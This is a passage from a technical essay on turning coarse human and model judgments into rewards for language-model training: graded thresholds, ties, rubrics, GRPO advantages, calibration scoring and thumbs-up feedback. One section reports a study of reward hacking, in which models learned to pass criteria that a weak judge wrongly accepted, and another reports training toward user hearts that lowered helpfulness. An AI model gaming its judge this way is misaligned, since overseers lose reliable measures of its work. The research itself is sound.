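Moving every label by one grade did no harm on this benchmark, and on RM-Bench accuracy fell only from 65.4% to 64.7%. The researchers credit the learned thresholds for this robustness, but it may instead be that exact grades contribute little to ranking. A shift of one grade can turn "A is slightly better" into a tie or into "A is better", but never into a preference for B, so it distorts the strength of preferences while mostly preserving their direction.

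The shifts were also equally likely in both directions, so they mostly canceled out. The experiment didn't include a rater who always exaggerates by one grade, whose errors wouldn't cancel out. The first column also gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. Accuracy was 3.8 points lower with 75% of the labels moved than with all of them moved, and that gap is larger than the average advantage of symmetric thresholds over the simpler losses.

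### What a tie is worth

A comparison-based reward model can learn from pairs marked "equal" if their target is 0.5, as in Christiano and colleagues' original system. Like many developers, Bansal and colleagues removed these pairs before training, reasoning that the loss couldn't use them. Liu and colleagues' experiments showed how overconfident a reward model can become when it is trained without ties.

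In the threshold model, a tie means that the perceived gap fell between the two innermost thresholds. If these are −0.5 and 0.5, raters would call a tie 24% of the time at a gap of 0.41 and 5% of the time at a gap of 2.94. A tie is about five times as likely for the closer pair, so it is good evidence that a gap is small. As the interval between the thresholds narrows, the pull of a tie approaches 1 − 2σ(g), which is the combined pull of one vote for each answer. A single label with a target of 0.5 pulls in the same direction with half the strength.

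They also share an assumption that may be wrong. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, a tie can mean that the answers are about equally good or that the rater is unsure which is better. Two nearly identical answers are about equally good. A careful, tedious answer and a lively, slightly inaccurate one may leave the rater unsure, as with the pony and the bicycle. The model gives both pairs a small gap, although each answer in the second pair may be much better than the other in some respect.

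Ties from language models have another source. Bansal and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 each pair of answers in both orders and recorded a tie whenever it changed its choice. Such a tie shows that the order affected the choice more than the difference between the answers did. This is probably some evidence that the difference is small, but it also depends on how sensitive the model is to order.

### Inferring strength without asking for it

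Data that developers already have, such as decision times, may also indicate how strong a preference is. People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. But some people are faster than others, and long answers take longer to read, so two seconds from one rater may reflect the same strength of preference as ten from another.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, deal with this by comparing response times only within groups, such as comparisons made by the same person. Within a group, the method ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster ones larger gaps. If the gaps in order are g₁, g₂, …, gₖ, the probability of that order is the product of terms of the form

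e^(gⱼ) / (e^(gⱼ) + … + e^(gₖ) + 1)

The 1 stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which always comes last. It trains the model to score the chosen answer above the rejected one. If a group contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to σ(g), the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose a rater chooses quickly in one comparison and slowly in another. If the model assigns both comparisons a gap of 1.5, the observed order has a probability of 37%. The probability rises to 49% if the quick comparison has a gap of 2 and the slow one a gap of 1, and falls to 22% if those gaps are reversed. The method uses only the order of the response times, so it doesn't need a formula to convert seconds into rewards.

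Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on artificial data with known utilities and simulated response times. To measure whether a model had learned preference strength, they correlated the sizes of its reward gaps with those of the true utility differences. ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry with 61% to 83% of the data, depending on the measure and how they simulated the choices. It improved ranking accuracy as well as the sizes of the gaps, which agrees with Pukdee and colleagues' finding that the two are connected. Shuffling the response times made the results notably worse, so the times contributed to ResponseRank's performance.

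The results were weaker on real data. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, the dataset with four annotations per pair, and repeated each run with 30 random seeds. Response times performed poorly, probably because they included the time annotators spent selecting categories and writing justifications. Using the preference strengths that annotators had stated (slight or clear) raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points over Bradley-Terry, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points.

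This is some of the most direct evidence on whether graded verdicts help with real human labels, and it favors votes over grades. But measuring agreement requires several people to judge each pair, which is the expense that finer scales are meant to avoid. The comparison with stated strength is also a little unfair, since the method could use only groups that contained both slight and clear preferences, and one label was much more common than the other. ResponseRank also discards ties, which Kaufmann and colleagues note could serve as evidence of small differences.

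Some of the benefit came from the ranking loss itself rather than from the strength information. On held-out MultiPref pairs, a model trained on random strength rankings still beat Bradley-Terry after three passes through the data each. The ranking loss seems to limit overfitting, much as smoothing does. On RewardBench 2, only informative rankings helped.

*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the reward model itself to estimate how strong each preference is. It trains the model to write dialogue in character as well as to score it, then sets a margin for each pair equal to the model's prediction loss on the rejected answer minus its loss on the chosen one. When the chosen answer is much easier for the model to predict, the model must also learn a larger reward gap. The complete system beat an ordinary Bradley-Terry model by 13% at ranking role-play answers, but it also learned from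 extra, unlabeled data, so the gain can't all be attributed to the margin. The margin reflects the model's confidence, which need not match how strongly people prefer one answer to the other. If the model is confidently wrong about what makes a good answer, its margins will be wrong in the same way.

### Grades for each answer

All of these methods assign a strength to the difference between two answers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead grades each answer, and learns the grades mostly from comparisons. For each answer, its reward model assigns a probability to each whole-number grade from 1 to 9. The chance that A beats B is the chance that a grade drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. Training maximizes this chance for the answer the rater chose. An answer's final reward is the average grade under its distribution.

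Comparisons alone don't determine what the nine grades mean. Suppose the model always gives B a 5, and gives A a 6 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4. A then beats B 60% of the time, like the answers in pair P. If the model instead gave A a 9 with probability 0.6 and a 1 with probability 0.4, the votes and the loss would be the same, but the gap between the average grades would rise from 0.2 to 0.8.

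To give the grades a fixed meaning, the researchers add a coarse label to some answers. "Bad" covers grades 1 to 3, "normal" covers 4 to 6, and "good" covers 7 to 9. Unlike a comparison, these labels can show that both answers to a question are bad. They also put answers to different questions on a common scale, though only for quality.

The researchers tested the method on role-play dialogue, where people had labeled answer quality in detail. The table shows an overall score for a seven-billion-parameter reward model trained either on role-play data alone or with an equal amount of general data added.

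| Method | Role-play data only | With general data |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Nine grades, comparisons only | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Nine grades, with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

Having the model infer nine grades from comparisons worked about as well as adding a margin to the usual loss. Labels from careful human raters, who marked answers as good, normal or bad, gave a clearer gain. On four general benchmarks, where a language model supplied the quality labels and people only lightly corrected them, adding the labels changed the average score by between −0.3 and +0.7 points, depending on model size. The researchers suspect that errors in those labels canceled much of the benefit.

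## Pass/fail rubrics and correctness checks as rewards

A label of good, normal or bad gives an answer a single grade, while a rubric scores it on several criteria separately and adds up the results. Gunjal and colleagues used these sums as rewards to train a language model, and one of their medical questions shows what information the sum keeps and loses.

The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 mEq (milliequivalents) but recommends about 150 mEq at first, because correcting too fast is risky. The rubric has seven criteria:

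- two essential ones (weight 1.0), to apply the right formula and to recommend about 150 mEq;
- three important ones (0.7), to show the calculation, to explain why the first dose is only partial, and to use the patient's weight and blood values;
- an optional one (0.3), to interpret the patient's base deficit, a measure of acidity;
- a pitfall (0.9), which an answer avoids by mentioning the risk of overcorrection.

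The weights sum to 5.3. The table scores four imaginary answers, assuming that the judge reads "about 150" strictly.

| Answer | Criteria it fails | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends 200 mEq, otherwise complete | Dose | 0.81 |
| Recommends 600 mEq, otherwise complete | Dose | 0.81 |
| Recommends 150 mEq, omits the blood values and the base deficit | Patient data, base deficit | 0.81 |
| Recommends 150 mEq, shows no calculation | Formula, calculation | 0.68 |

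The rubric penalizes a slightly wrong dose as much as one that is four times the right amount. Both answers also tie with one that gets the dose right but omits some background. The last answer is safe but ranks below the 600 mEq one, because the rubric in effect counts the calculation twice and the dose once. The dataset's finer weights, from 1 to 5, produce the same ties and order.

*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) argues that a rubric still measures more finely than a single check, even when different patterns of passes have the same total. It calls this having "more ways to be partly right". Here the seven verdicts can form 128 patterns, which the weights reduce to 34 distinct scores, compared with two for a single pass/fail check.

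Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when a judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer one grade from 1 to 10, instead of summing the criteria with fixed weights, which they call brittle. Models trained this way scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, than models trained on grades given without a rubric. In a separate comparison on HealthBench, models trained with physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. Those trained with model-written rubrics scored 35.9% when the model writing the rubric was given a reference answer and 32.0% when it wasn't. So access to a reference answer mattered more than whether a person or a model wrote the criteria.

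### How training turns verdicts into magnitudes

The score is not yet what pushes the model. Gunjal and colleagues trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and training compares them with each other. Each answer's probability goes up or down in proportion to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

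If each answer either passes or fails, and a share p of the group passes, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). A pass then has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and a failure has an advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)). The table gives the values for groups of eight, with and without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Passes among eight | Pass, centered only | Failure, centered only | Pass, divided | Failure, divided |
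|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | | 0 | |

In a group of eight answers, a lone pass is reinforced seven times as strongly as each pass in a group where seven pass. Subtracting the mean creates that ratio, and dividing by the standard deviation gives lopsided groups more influence relative to evenly split ones. These magnitudes measure how rarely the current model succeeds on a prompt. That may be a sensible way to direct training towards things the model hasn't learned yet, but the magnitudes don't measure how good the answer is or how much the question matters. A lone correct answer gets +2.65 whether it answers a trivia question or gives a safe dose.

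The division can also erase a rubric's weights. Suppose eight answers get identical verdicts, except that one meets the optional criterion. Its score is only 0.06 higher, but its advantage is +2.65, the same as if it were the only correct answer among the eight. Whenever a single criterion separates the answers in a group, its weight cancels out. If several criteria vary, only their relative weights matter. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, found that 52% to 81% of criteria got the same verdict for every answer in a group, so relatively few criteria may affect the advantages on a given prompt.

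### Partial credit and vetoes

The most direct way to distinguish a near miss from a failure is to let the judge give half a point. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. A program checks criteria that have a definite value, such as a number or a time, and a language model scores the rest 0, 0.5 or 1. The whole reward falls to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them, so extra detail can't make up for a basic error.

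On the bicarbonate rubric, half credit for 200 mEq would raise that answer to 0.91, and the 600 mEq answer would drop to zero. The safe answer without a calculation would also drop to zero, because the formula is another essential criterion. A rule like this helps only if the rubric's author chose the essential criteria well. *V-Rubrics* (2026) uses a narrower veto, which cancels an answer's credit when it contains an error that the rubric lists as a pitfall.

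Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on three datasets. Compared with a plain correctness reward, their method raised the average over 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1, and from 77.4 to 78.2. The gains are consistent but can't be attributed to partial credit, because the method also changed how the judge worked and how scores were spread within a group. They also used the same benchmarks to pick the best checkpoint of each run.

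### The judge's probability in place of its verdict

A model that judges a criterion assigns a probability to "Yes" before it answers, and training could use that probability as the reward. It might be 0.4 for a dose of 200 mEq and 0.01 for 600 mEq, which would distinguish the two answers without extra labeling. The probability measures the judge's confidence that the answer meets the criterion, so it reflects the size of an error only where large errors are easier to recognize.

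In practice, most of these probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, start from the raw score ln P(Yes) − ln P(No), which the logistic function converts to a probability. With Mistral-7B as the judge, raw scores were on average 22 points higher when an answer met a criterion than when it didn't. A score of 5 already gives a probability of 0.993, so scores of 8 and 20 give almost the same probability. In one group of answers, 23 of 24 scores became probabilities of nearly 0 or 1, little different from yes/no verdicts.

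Adding up the raw scores avoids this but lets one extreme score decide the total. Suppose answer A scores 5, 5 and −10 on three criteria, and answer B scores −5, −5 and 25, where a positive score means the criterion is met. B wins by 15 to 0, although it meets only one criterion and A meets two. Fan and colleagues call the underlying problem reward gain imbalance. The judge separates passes from failures by a wider margin on some criteria than on others, so criteria with equal weights have unequal influence.

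Rescaling every criterion to the same margin made the rankings worse, even when the researchers used the correct labels to do it, because dividing by a small margin also magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. Clipping worked better. For each group of answers, their method finds the typical low and high scores and moves any score outside that range to the nearest end. In the example, clipping to the range from −5 to 5 puts A ahead by 5 to −5.

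The first two columns of figures below show how often each kind of score put a group of four answers in exactly the right order, with one column for each judge. The last column shows Mistral-7B's WritingBench score after training on each kind of score, compared with 43.3 before training.

| Score for each criterion | Order correct, Mistral-7B judge | Order correct, Qwen3.6-27B judge | WritingBench after training |
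|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict (0 or 1) | 31.4% | 62.8% | not tested |
| Probability | 74.6% | 85.1% | 48.5 |
| Raw score | 75.3% | 84.9% | 45.8 |
| Clipped raw score | 77.2% | 85.4% | 52.2 |

Plain verdicts did worst, largely because a single wrong verdict can make two answers tie, and the test counts ties as errors. So even nearly saturated probabilities preserve some useful information. A better judge doubled the accuracy of plain verdicts. Probabilities and raw scores ranked answers about equally well but differed by almost three points after training, another sign that ranking accuracy only loosely predicts training results. The test defines the better answer as the one that meets more criteria, so it can't show whether any method correctly handles ties like those in the bicarbonate example.

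Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained one model on probabilities from a simple classifier run on the internal state of a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, and another on verdicts from an 8-billion-parameter judge. The rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643 with the probabilities and to 0.594 with the verdicts. But the small judge was also more accurate (0.835 against 0.609 on a measure where 1 is perfect), which alone could explain the difference.

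### Inferring quality from the pattern of passes

Yazdani and colleagues keep the yes-or-no verdicts and replace the addition. They borrow item response theory, which test designers use to estimate ability from the questions a person gets right. Each answer has an unknown quality z, and each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which describes how sharply the criterion separates good answers from bad ones. The chance of a pass is

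P(pass) = Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, rising from 0 to 1. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and keeps learning from new verdicts as training continues. The reward is the quality that best explains the whole pattern of passes and failures, given a prior expectation that most answers are near average.

Suppose a rubric has two equally weighted criteria, an easy one (b = 0) and a hard one (b = 2), both with a = 1. Under a weighted sum, an answer that passes only one criterion gets half the points, whichever one it passes. With a standard normal prior, the inferred quality is about 0.4 for passing only the easy criterion and about 0.6 for passing only the hard one. The two answers would still tie if Φ were the logistic function instead of the normal cumulative distribution, because their order would then depend only on the sum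 of the discriminations of the passed criteria. With the normal Φ and equal discriminations, the method separated 83% of tied pairs in the medical data and 39% in the science data.

Breaking ties helped one model and made little difference to two others. The researchers measured the percentage of criteria that answers met after training, averaged over four datasets. Their method scored 1.7 points higher than the weighted sum on Qwen3.5-4B, 0.1 higher on Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.2 lower on Qwen3.5-2B. Each figure comes from a single training run per method. A more practical benefit was that the method could judge only half the criteria, choosing the most informative ones for each group, and still score within 0.1 points of the weighted sum.

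The approach assumes that all criteria measure one underlying quality. It also weights criteria by how informative they are about that quality rather than by how important they are. If most answers get a dose wrong, the model treats the dose as a hard criterion, and failing a hard criterion is only weak evidence of poor quality. A dangerous mistake could then lower the score less than omitting a trivial detail that most answers include.

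### Gains that the criteria miss

None of these repairs can help with a flaw that no criterion mentions, because they all take the criteria as given. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this problem from mistakes by the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), then had three leading models from different companies check the results.

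They first measured what share of the criteria that the model had newly learned to pass were rejected by all three checkers. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Before training, the weak judge had wrongly passed about 10% of all medical criteria. That figure has a different denominator, but the rise during training suggests that the model increasingly learned whatever the judge would wrongly accept.

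The wrongly accepted answers fell into three groups of similar size. Some met only part of a criterion with several requirements. Others never stated the required point, and the judge inferred it. The rest mentioned only a related idea or the right topic. Both judges made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, but its training reward did not show the decline.

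The strong judge didn't solve the second problem. After medical training with it, the three checkers preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. They also graded five qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
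| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. Criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require an answer to be correct or to avoid something carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Such errors are hard to cover in a rubric because its writer can list the facts a good answer should mention but not every false or irrelevant thing a model might add.

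This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, and they trained each configuration only once. Models also made the comparisons on both sides. Still, the result is relevant to the view that a verdict leaves out the reasons behind it. A rubric restores only the reasons that someone wrote down, and training can improve an answer on those points at the expense of the rest.

### Why a correctness reward encourages guessing

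When a program can check the answer, developers often reward only correctness, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing right, a guess earns 0.05 on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing is therefore never worse than abstaining, however unlikely it is to succeed. A lucky guess also gets the same reward as a well-founded answer.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) connect this incentive to hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods confidently. They prove that if a grader awards only 0 or 1 and always gives 0 for abstaining, abstaining is never the best choice. Of the benchmarks they reviewed from popular leaderboards, only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. Selecting models by such scores creates the same incentive as training on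 them.

A penalty for wrong answers would change when guessing is worthwhile. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, for instance, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. But the developer then has to choose one threshold for everyone, and a person looking for ideas may want a different threshold from a person checking a drug dose.

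### Adding a reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with its answer, which leaves the threshold to the reader. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = c − (q − c)²

The subtracted term is the Brier score. Suppose the answer has a probability p of being correct. The average Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p − p². Subtracting this from the average correctness, p, leaves

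average reward = p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the model reports its true chance of being right (q = p). That reward is p², which grows with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model reports 60% confidence and 0.20 if it reports certainty. Guessing still isn't worse than abstaining, because a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.0025 on average with honest confidence, but the model now reports that its confidence is low.

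The reward needs both correctness and the Brier score. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence. The logarithmic score, which is also a proper scoring rule, has a similar problem even when combined with correctness. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. The deliberate error is the better choice whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty never exceeds 1.

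Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a reading test, after removing some of the passages needed to answer them. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error (in percentage points) on similar questions and on six other datasets. The classifier in the third row is a second model, trained on correct/incorrect labels to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

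| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other data | Calibration error, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

The results support the statistical view of coarse labels. Every label was a 0 or a 1, yet training with a proper scoring rule produced graded confidence that was nearly calibrated on familiar questions, both in the model trained with the combined reward and in the classifier. The labels already contained the information, but the plain correctness reward gave the model no incentive to report it. Asking the correctness-trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 37 to 34 points, so the improvement came mainly from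 the reward. On unfamiliar data, the error was still large, at 21 points.

Later experiments found a loss of accuracy that the theory doesn't predict. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared the same rewards on mathematics. Adding the Brier score lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 56.9% to 54.8%, and of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 59.5% to 52.1%. The derivation above describes the best possible model, and training may stop well short of it.

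Lee and Lee's remedy has the model also report its confidence in the reasoning that led to the answer. When the answer is right, the reward penalizes any difference between the two confidences, and when it is wrong, it penalizes confidence in the reasoning. Accuracy recovered to 56.5% for Qwen and 56.7% for Llama. Calibration error on unfamiliar data fell from 20 to 16 points for Qwen and from 28 to 19 for Llama. However, the extra penalties discourage honest reporting. If both have a weight of 1, a model that knows its answer has a 60% chance of being right earns the highest expected reward by reporting 48%. This deliberate caution may work well because models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar questions, but the developer chose the correction rather than deriving it from the labels.

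### When group normalization distorts confidence

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can push a model towards overconfident predictions even when its reward is a proper scoring rule. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that this happens when outcomes are random. Suppose a model must predict whether a randomly chosen rater will prefer A in pair P, where 60% do, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave the actual outcome. Its eight predictions are all close to 60%. Raising a prediction by one percentage point gains about 0.017 if the rater picks A and loses about 0.025 if the rater picks B. The gains and losses cancel on average, as they do under cross-entropy.

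All eight predictions in a group are scored against the same outcome, so the rewards are more spread out when B wins than when A wins. Dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference, so gains and losses become the same size. Because gains are more frequent, the prediction rises. This also happens at 70% and at 90%, so the prediction keeps rising towards 100%. In effect, the division turns the logarithmic score into absolute error, which rewards overstating the majority's share. Bereket and Leskovec found that subtracting the mean without dividing kept predictions calibrated.

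*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, leaves out the division for this reason. It proves more generally that the division shifts the best prediction unless rewards are equally spread out under every outcome. Depending on those spreads, predictions can also become too cautious or favor the wrong outcome.

In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) replace the correct/incorrect target with an estimated probability of error. They sample several answers to each question, measure how much the meanings vary, and convert this variation into a probability using a separate set of questions with known answers. The model's reward increases as its stated uncertainty gets closer to that probability. They use absolute error, which is safe here because the target is a graded number instead of a random 0 or 1.

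On trivia questions, calibration error was 7.2 points with the graded targets and 15.7 with a Brier reward on correct/incorrect labels. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that neither model had trained on, the errors were 3.2 and 33.3 points. The two models distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well, so the graded targets improved the values of the stated probabilities more than their ranking. Part of the difference may come from the training method, since each group of predictions concerned a single answer that was either right or wrong. If the researchers' version of GRPO divided by the standard deviation, the Brier reward would have been subject to the bias that Bereket and Leskovec describe.

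## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as rewards

A chatbot user who presses thumbs up applies a personal test, unlike a program that checks sums, which applies the same test to every answer. The user usually hasn't seen any other answer, and most users give no rating. Developers still want these ratings because they cost almost nothing to collect and come from the people who use the product.

### One answer at a time

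A rater's general strictness cancels out when the rater compares two answers to the same prompt, but not when the rater gives each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Suppose one user approves of 90% of the answers she rates and another approves of 30%, although the answers are equally good. If she mostly asks for recipes and he mostly asks for code, a model that predicts approval will score recipe answers about 3 points higher in log-odds than code answers (ln 9 − ln(3/7) = 3.04).

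That offset does no harm by itself, because the ideal model under a KL penalty depends only on the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. It can cause harm if the reward model links the offset to a feature of the answers. For example, if recipe answers are chattier than code answers, the reward model may also give chatty code a higher score.

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) describe a similar problem in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, its thumbs up come mainly from writing prompts and its thumbs down mainly from coding prompts. To correct for this, they multiply the loss on each thumbs down by the estimated odds that its prompt came from the thumbs-up data. If coding prompts attract nine thumbs down for every thumbs up, each of those thumbs down counts a ninth as much as it otherwise would. This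 weighting gives both sets of labels the same mix of prompts, but it also gives each thumbs down the least weight on the kinds of prompts that draw the highest share of them.

Training a reward model on single rated answers instead of pairs may lose fairly little accuracy. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a public dataset of comparisons, kept one random answer from each pair and labeled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A reward model trained on these single answers predicted preferences about 3% less accurately than one trained on the full pairs, and the difference became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. But every label still came from someone who had seen both answers, so the test doesn't cover users who rate a single answer by their own standards or don't rate it at all.

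### What silence counts as

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 replies in a warm style and 1,000 in a plain style. The warm replies get 20 thumbs up and 2 thumbs down, and the plain ones get 10 up and 1 down. The table shows three ways to count the users who pressed nothing. The gap is the difference between the two styles in the log-odds that a classifier would learn.

| Silence counts as | Warm | Plain | Gap in favor of warm |
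|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (left out) | 90.9% | 90.9% | 0 |
| Not a thumbs up | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.70 |
| Not a thumbs down | 99.8% | 99.9% | −0.69 |

The same clicks can produce rewards that favor the warm style, the plain style or neither, depending on how they are scored. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.70 in favor of the warm style multiplies the odds of a warm reply by about 1,100. The warm replies drew twice as many thumbs-up and twice as many thumbs-down as the plain ones, so counting no reaction as "not up" gives them a higher reward.

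None of the three methods reveals what the silent users thought. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied, but satisfied users rate a reply 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 4% of the time. Only 37% of the ratings will then be thumbs up, and collecting more ratings won't correct this. The statistical defense of coarse labels holds only if the ratings come from a random sample of all users, but here users choose whether to rate.

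### How KTO learns from single labels

Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) for labels that rate one response at a time. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, that each further gain matters less, and that losses weigh more than equal gains. In their experiments with money, the median person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains.

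Write s for ln(π / π_ref), which measures how much more likely training has made an answer. The reference point z is the average of s over the model's own answers, which is the KL divergence from the starting model. KTO's losses are

thumbs up: loss = a × (1 − σ(β(s − z)))

thumbs down: loss = b × (1 − σ(β(z − s)))

where a and b are weights that the developer sets. In DPO, the losing answer's own s stands where z stands here. Sampling fresh answers to calculate z would be slow, so KTO estimates it by matching prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch.

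The push on an answer is proportional to σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), where u = β(s − z). This product is 0.25 when u is 0, and below 0.007 when u is 5 or −5. So if training has already made an answer much less likely, a thumbs up on it has almost no effect, whereas cross-entropy would push hardest there. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this protects against mislabeled examples but risks ignoring correct ones that are hard to learn.

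In return, KTO loses information about the strength of approval. If a share p of an answer's ratings are thumbs up, KTO pushes the answer up on average when ap is greater than b(1 − p), and down when it is smaller. With equal weights (a = b), it keeps pushing up both an answer with 60% approval and one with 95%, though it pushes the first more slowly. Like the symmetric losses that Nishimori and colleagues tested, KTO learns whether an answer falls above or below a threshold.

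The weights set that bar. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making the total weight of the thumbs up between 1 and 1.5 times that of the thumbs down. When the two totals are equal, the bar is the average approval rate in the data. If the developer in the example above leaves out unrated replies, the bar is 91%. Both styles have that approval rate, so on average KTO pushes neither up nor down. If the developer counts unrated replies as thumbs down, the bar drops to 1.5%, and KTO pushes warm replies up and plain ones down.

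Psychology inspired the method more than it justifies it. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the original value function with the logistic curve because it was easier to train on, and by default they weight gains and losses equally, which removes the extra weight on losses. They also write that people almost certainly don't value text the way they value gambles.

### How KTO compares with DPO

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in two studies. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained models of several sizes under the same conditions.

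| Model | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, 7 billion parameters (Ethayarajh and colleagues) | 53.5% | 40.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion (Li) | 51.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion (Li) | 80.2% | 83.9% |

With Zephyr, KTO still reached 50.0% accuracy when it saw only one answer from each pair. Much of its advantage came from the shape of the loss. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced σ with ln σ, as in DPO, accuracy fell to 42.5%. KTO did not show the same advantage in two other studies. Li tested 19 alternatives to the DPO loss, including KTO, at the smaller Qwen size, and none did significantly better than DPO. On Anthropic's dialogue data, Jung and colleagues found that KTO improved win rates only about half as much as DPO.

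Jung and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier with cross-entropy loss, using DPO's implied reward as its score. They proved that this loss is always higher than the DPO loss on the same pairs, so reducing it also pushes the DPO loss down. The classifier did worse than DPO until they subtracted a reference point halfway between the average rewards of good and bad answers. It then beat DPO in two of four combinations of model and dataset. A good reference point may therefore matter more than a theory of gains and losses. Cross-entropy can also, in principle, preserve approval rates that KTO discards.

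All of these experiments made their good and bad labels from comparisons, scores or a model's own answers to mathematics problems. They show that a model can learn from unpaired labels, but not what it learns from actual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model on real user reactions. Users of the company's chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, and about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers used a million replies, labeling each one 1 if it got a heart and 0 if it got another reaction or none. They raised the share of hearts in this data to 10%, which adds about 4.7 to every reply's log-odds of getting a heart and so doesn't change the differences between replies. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that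 each version had produced.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety and either 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
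| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

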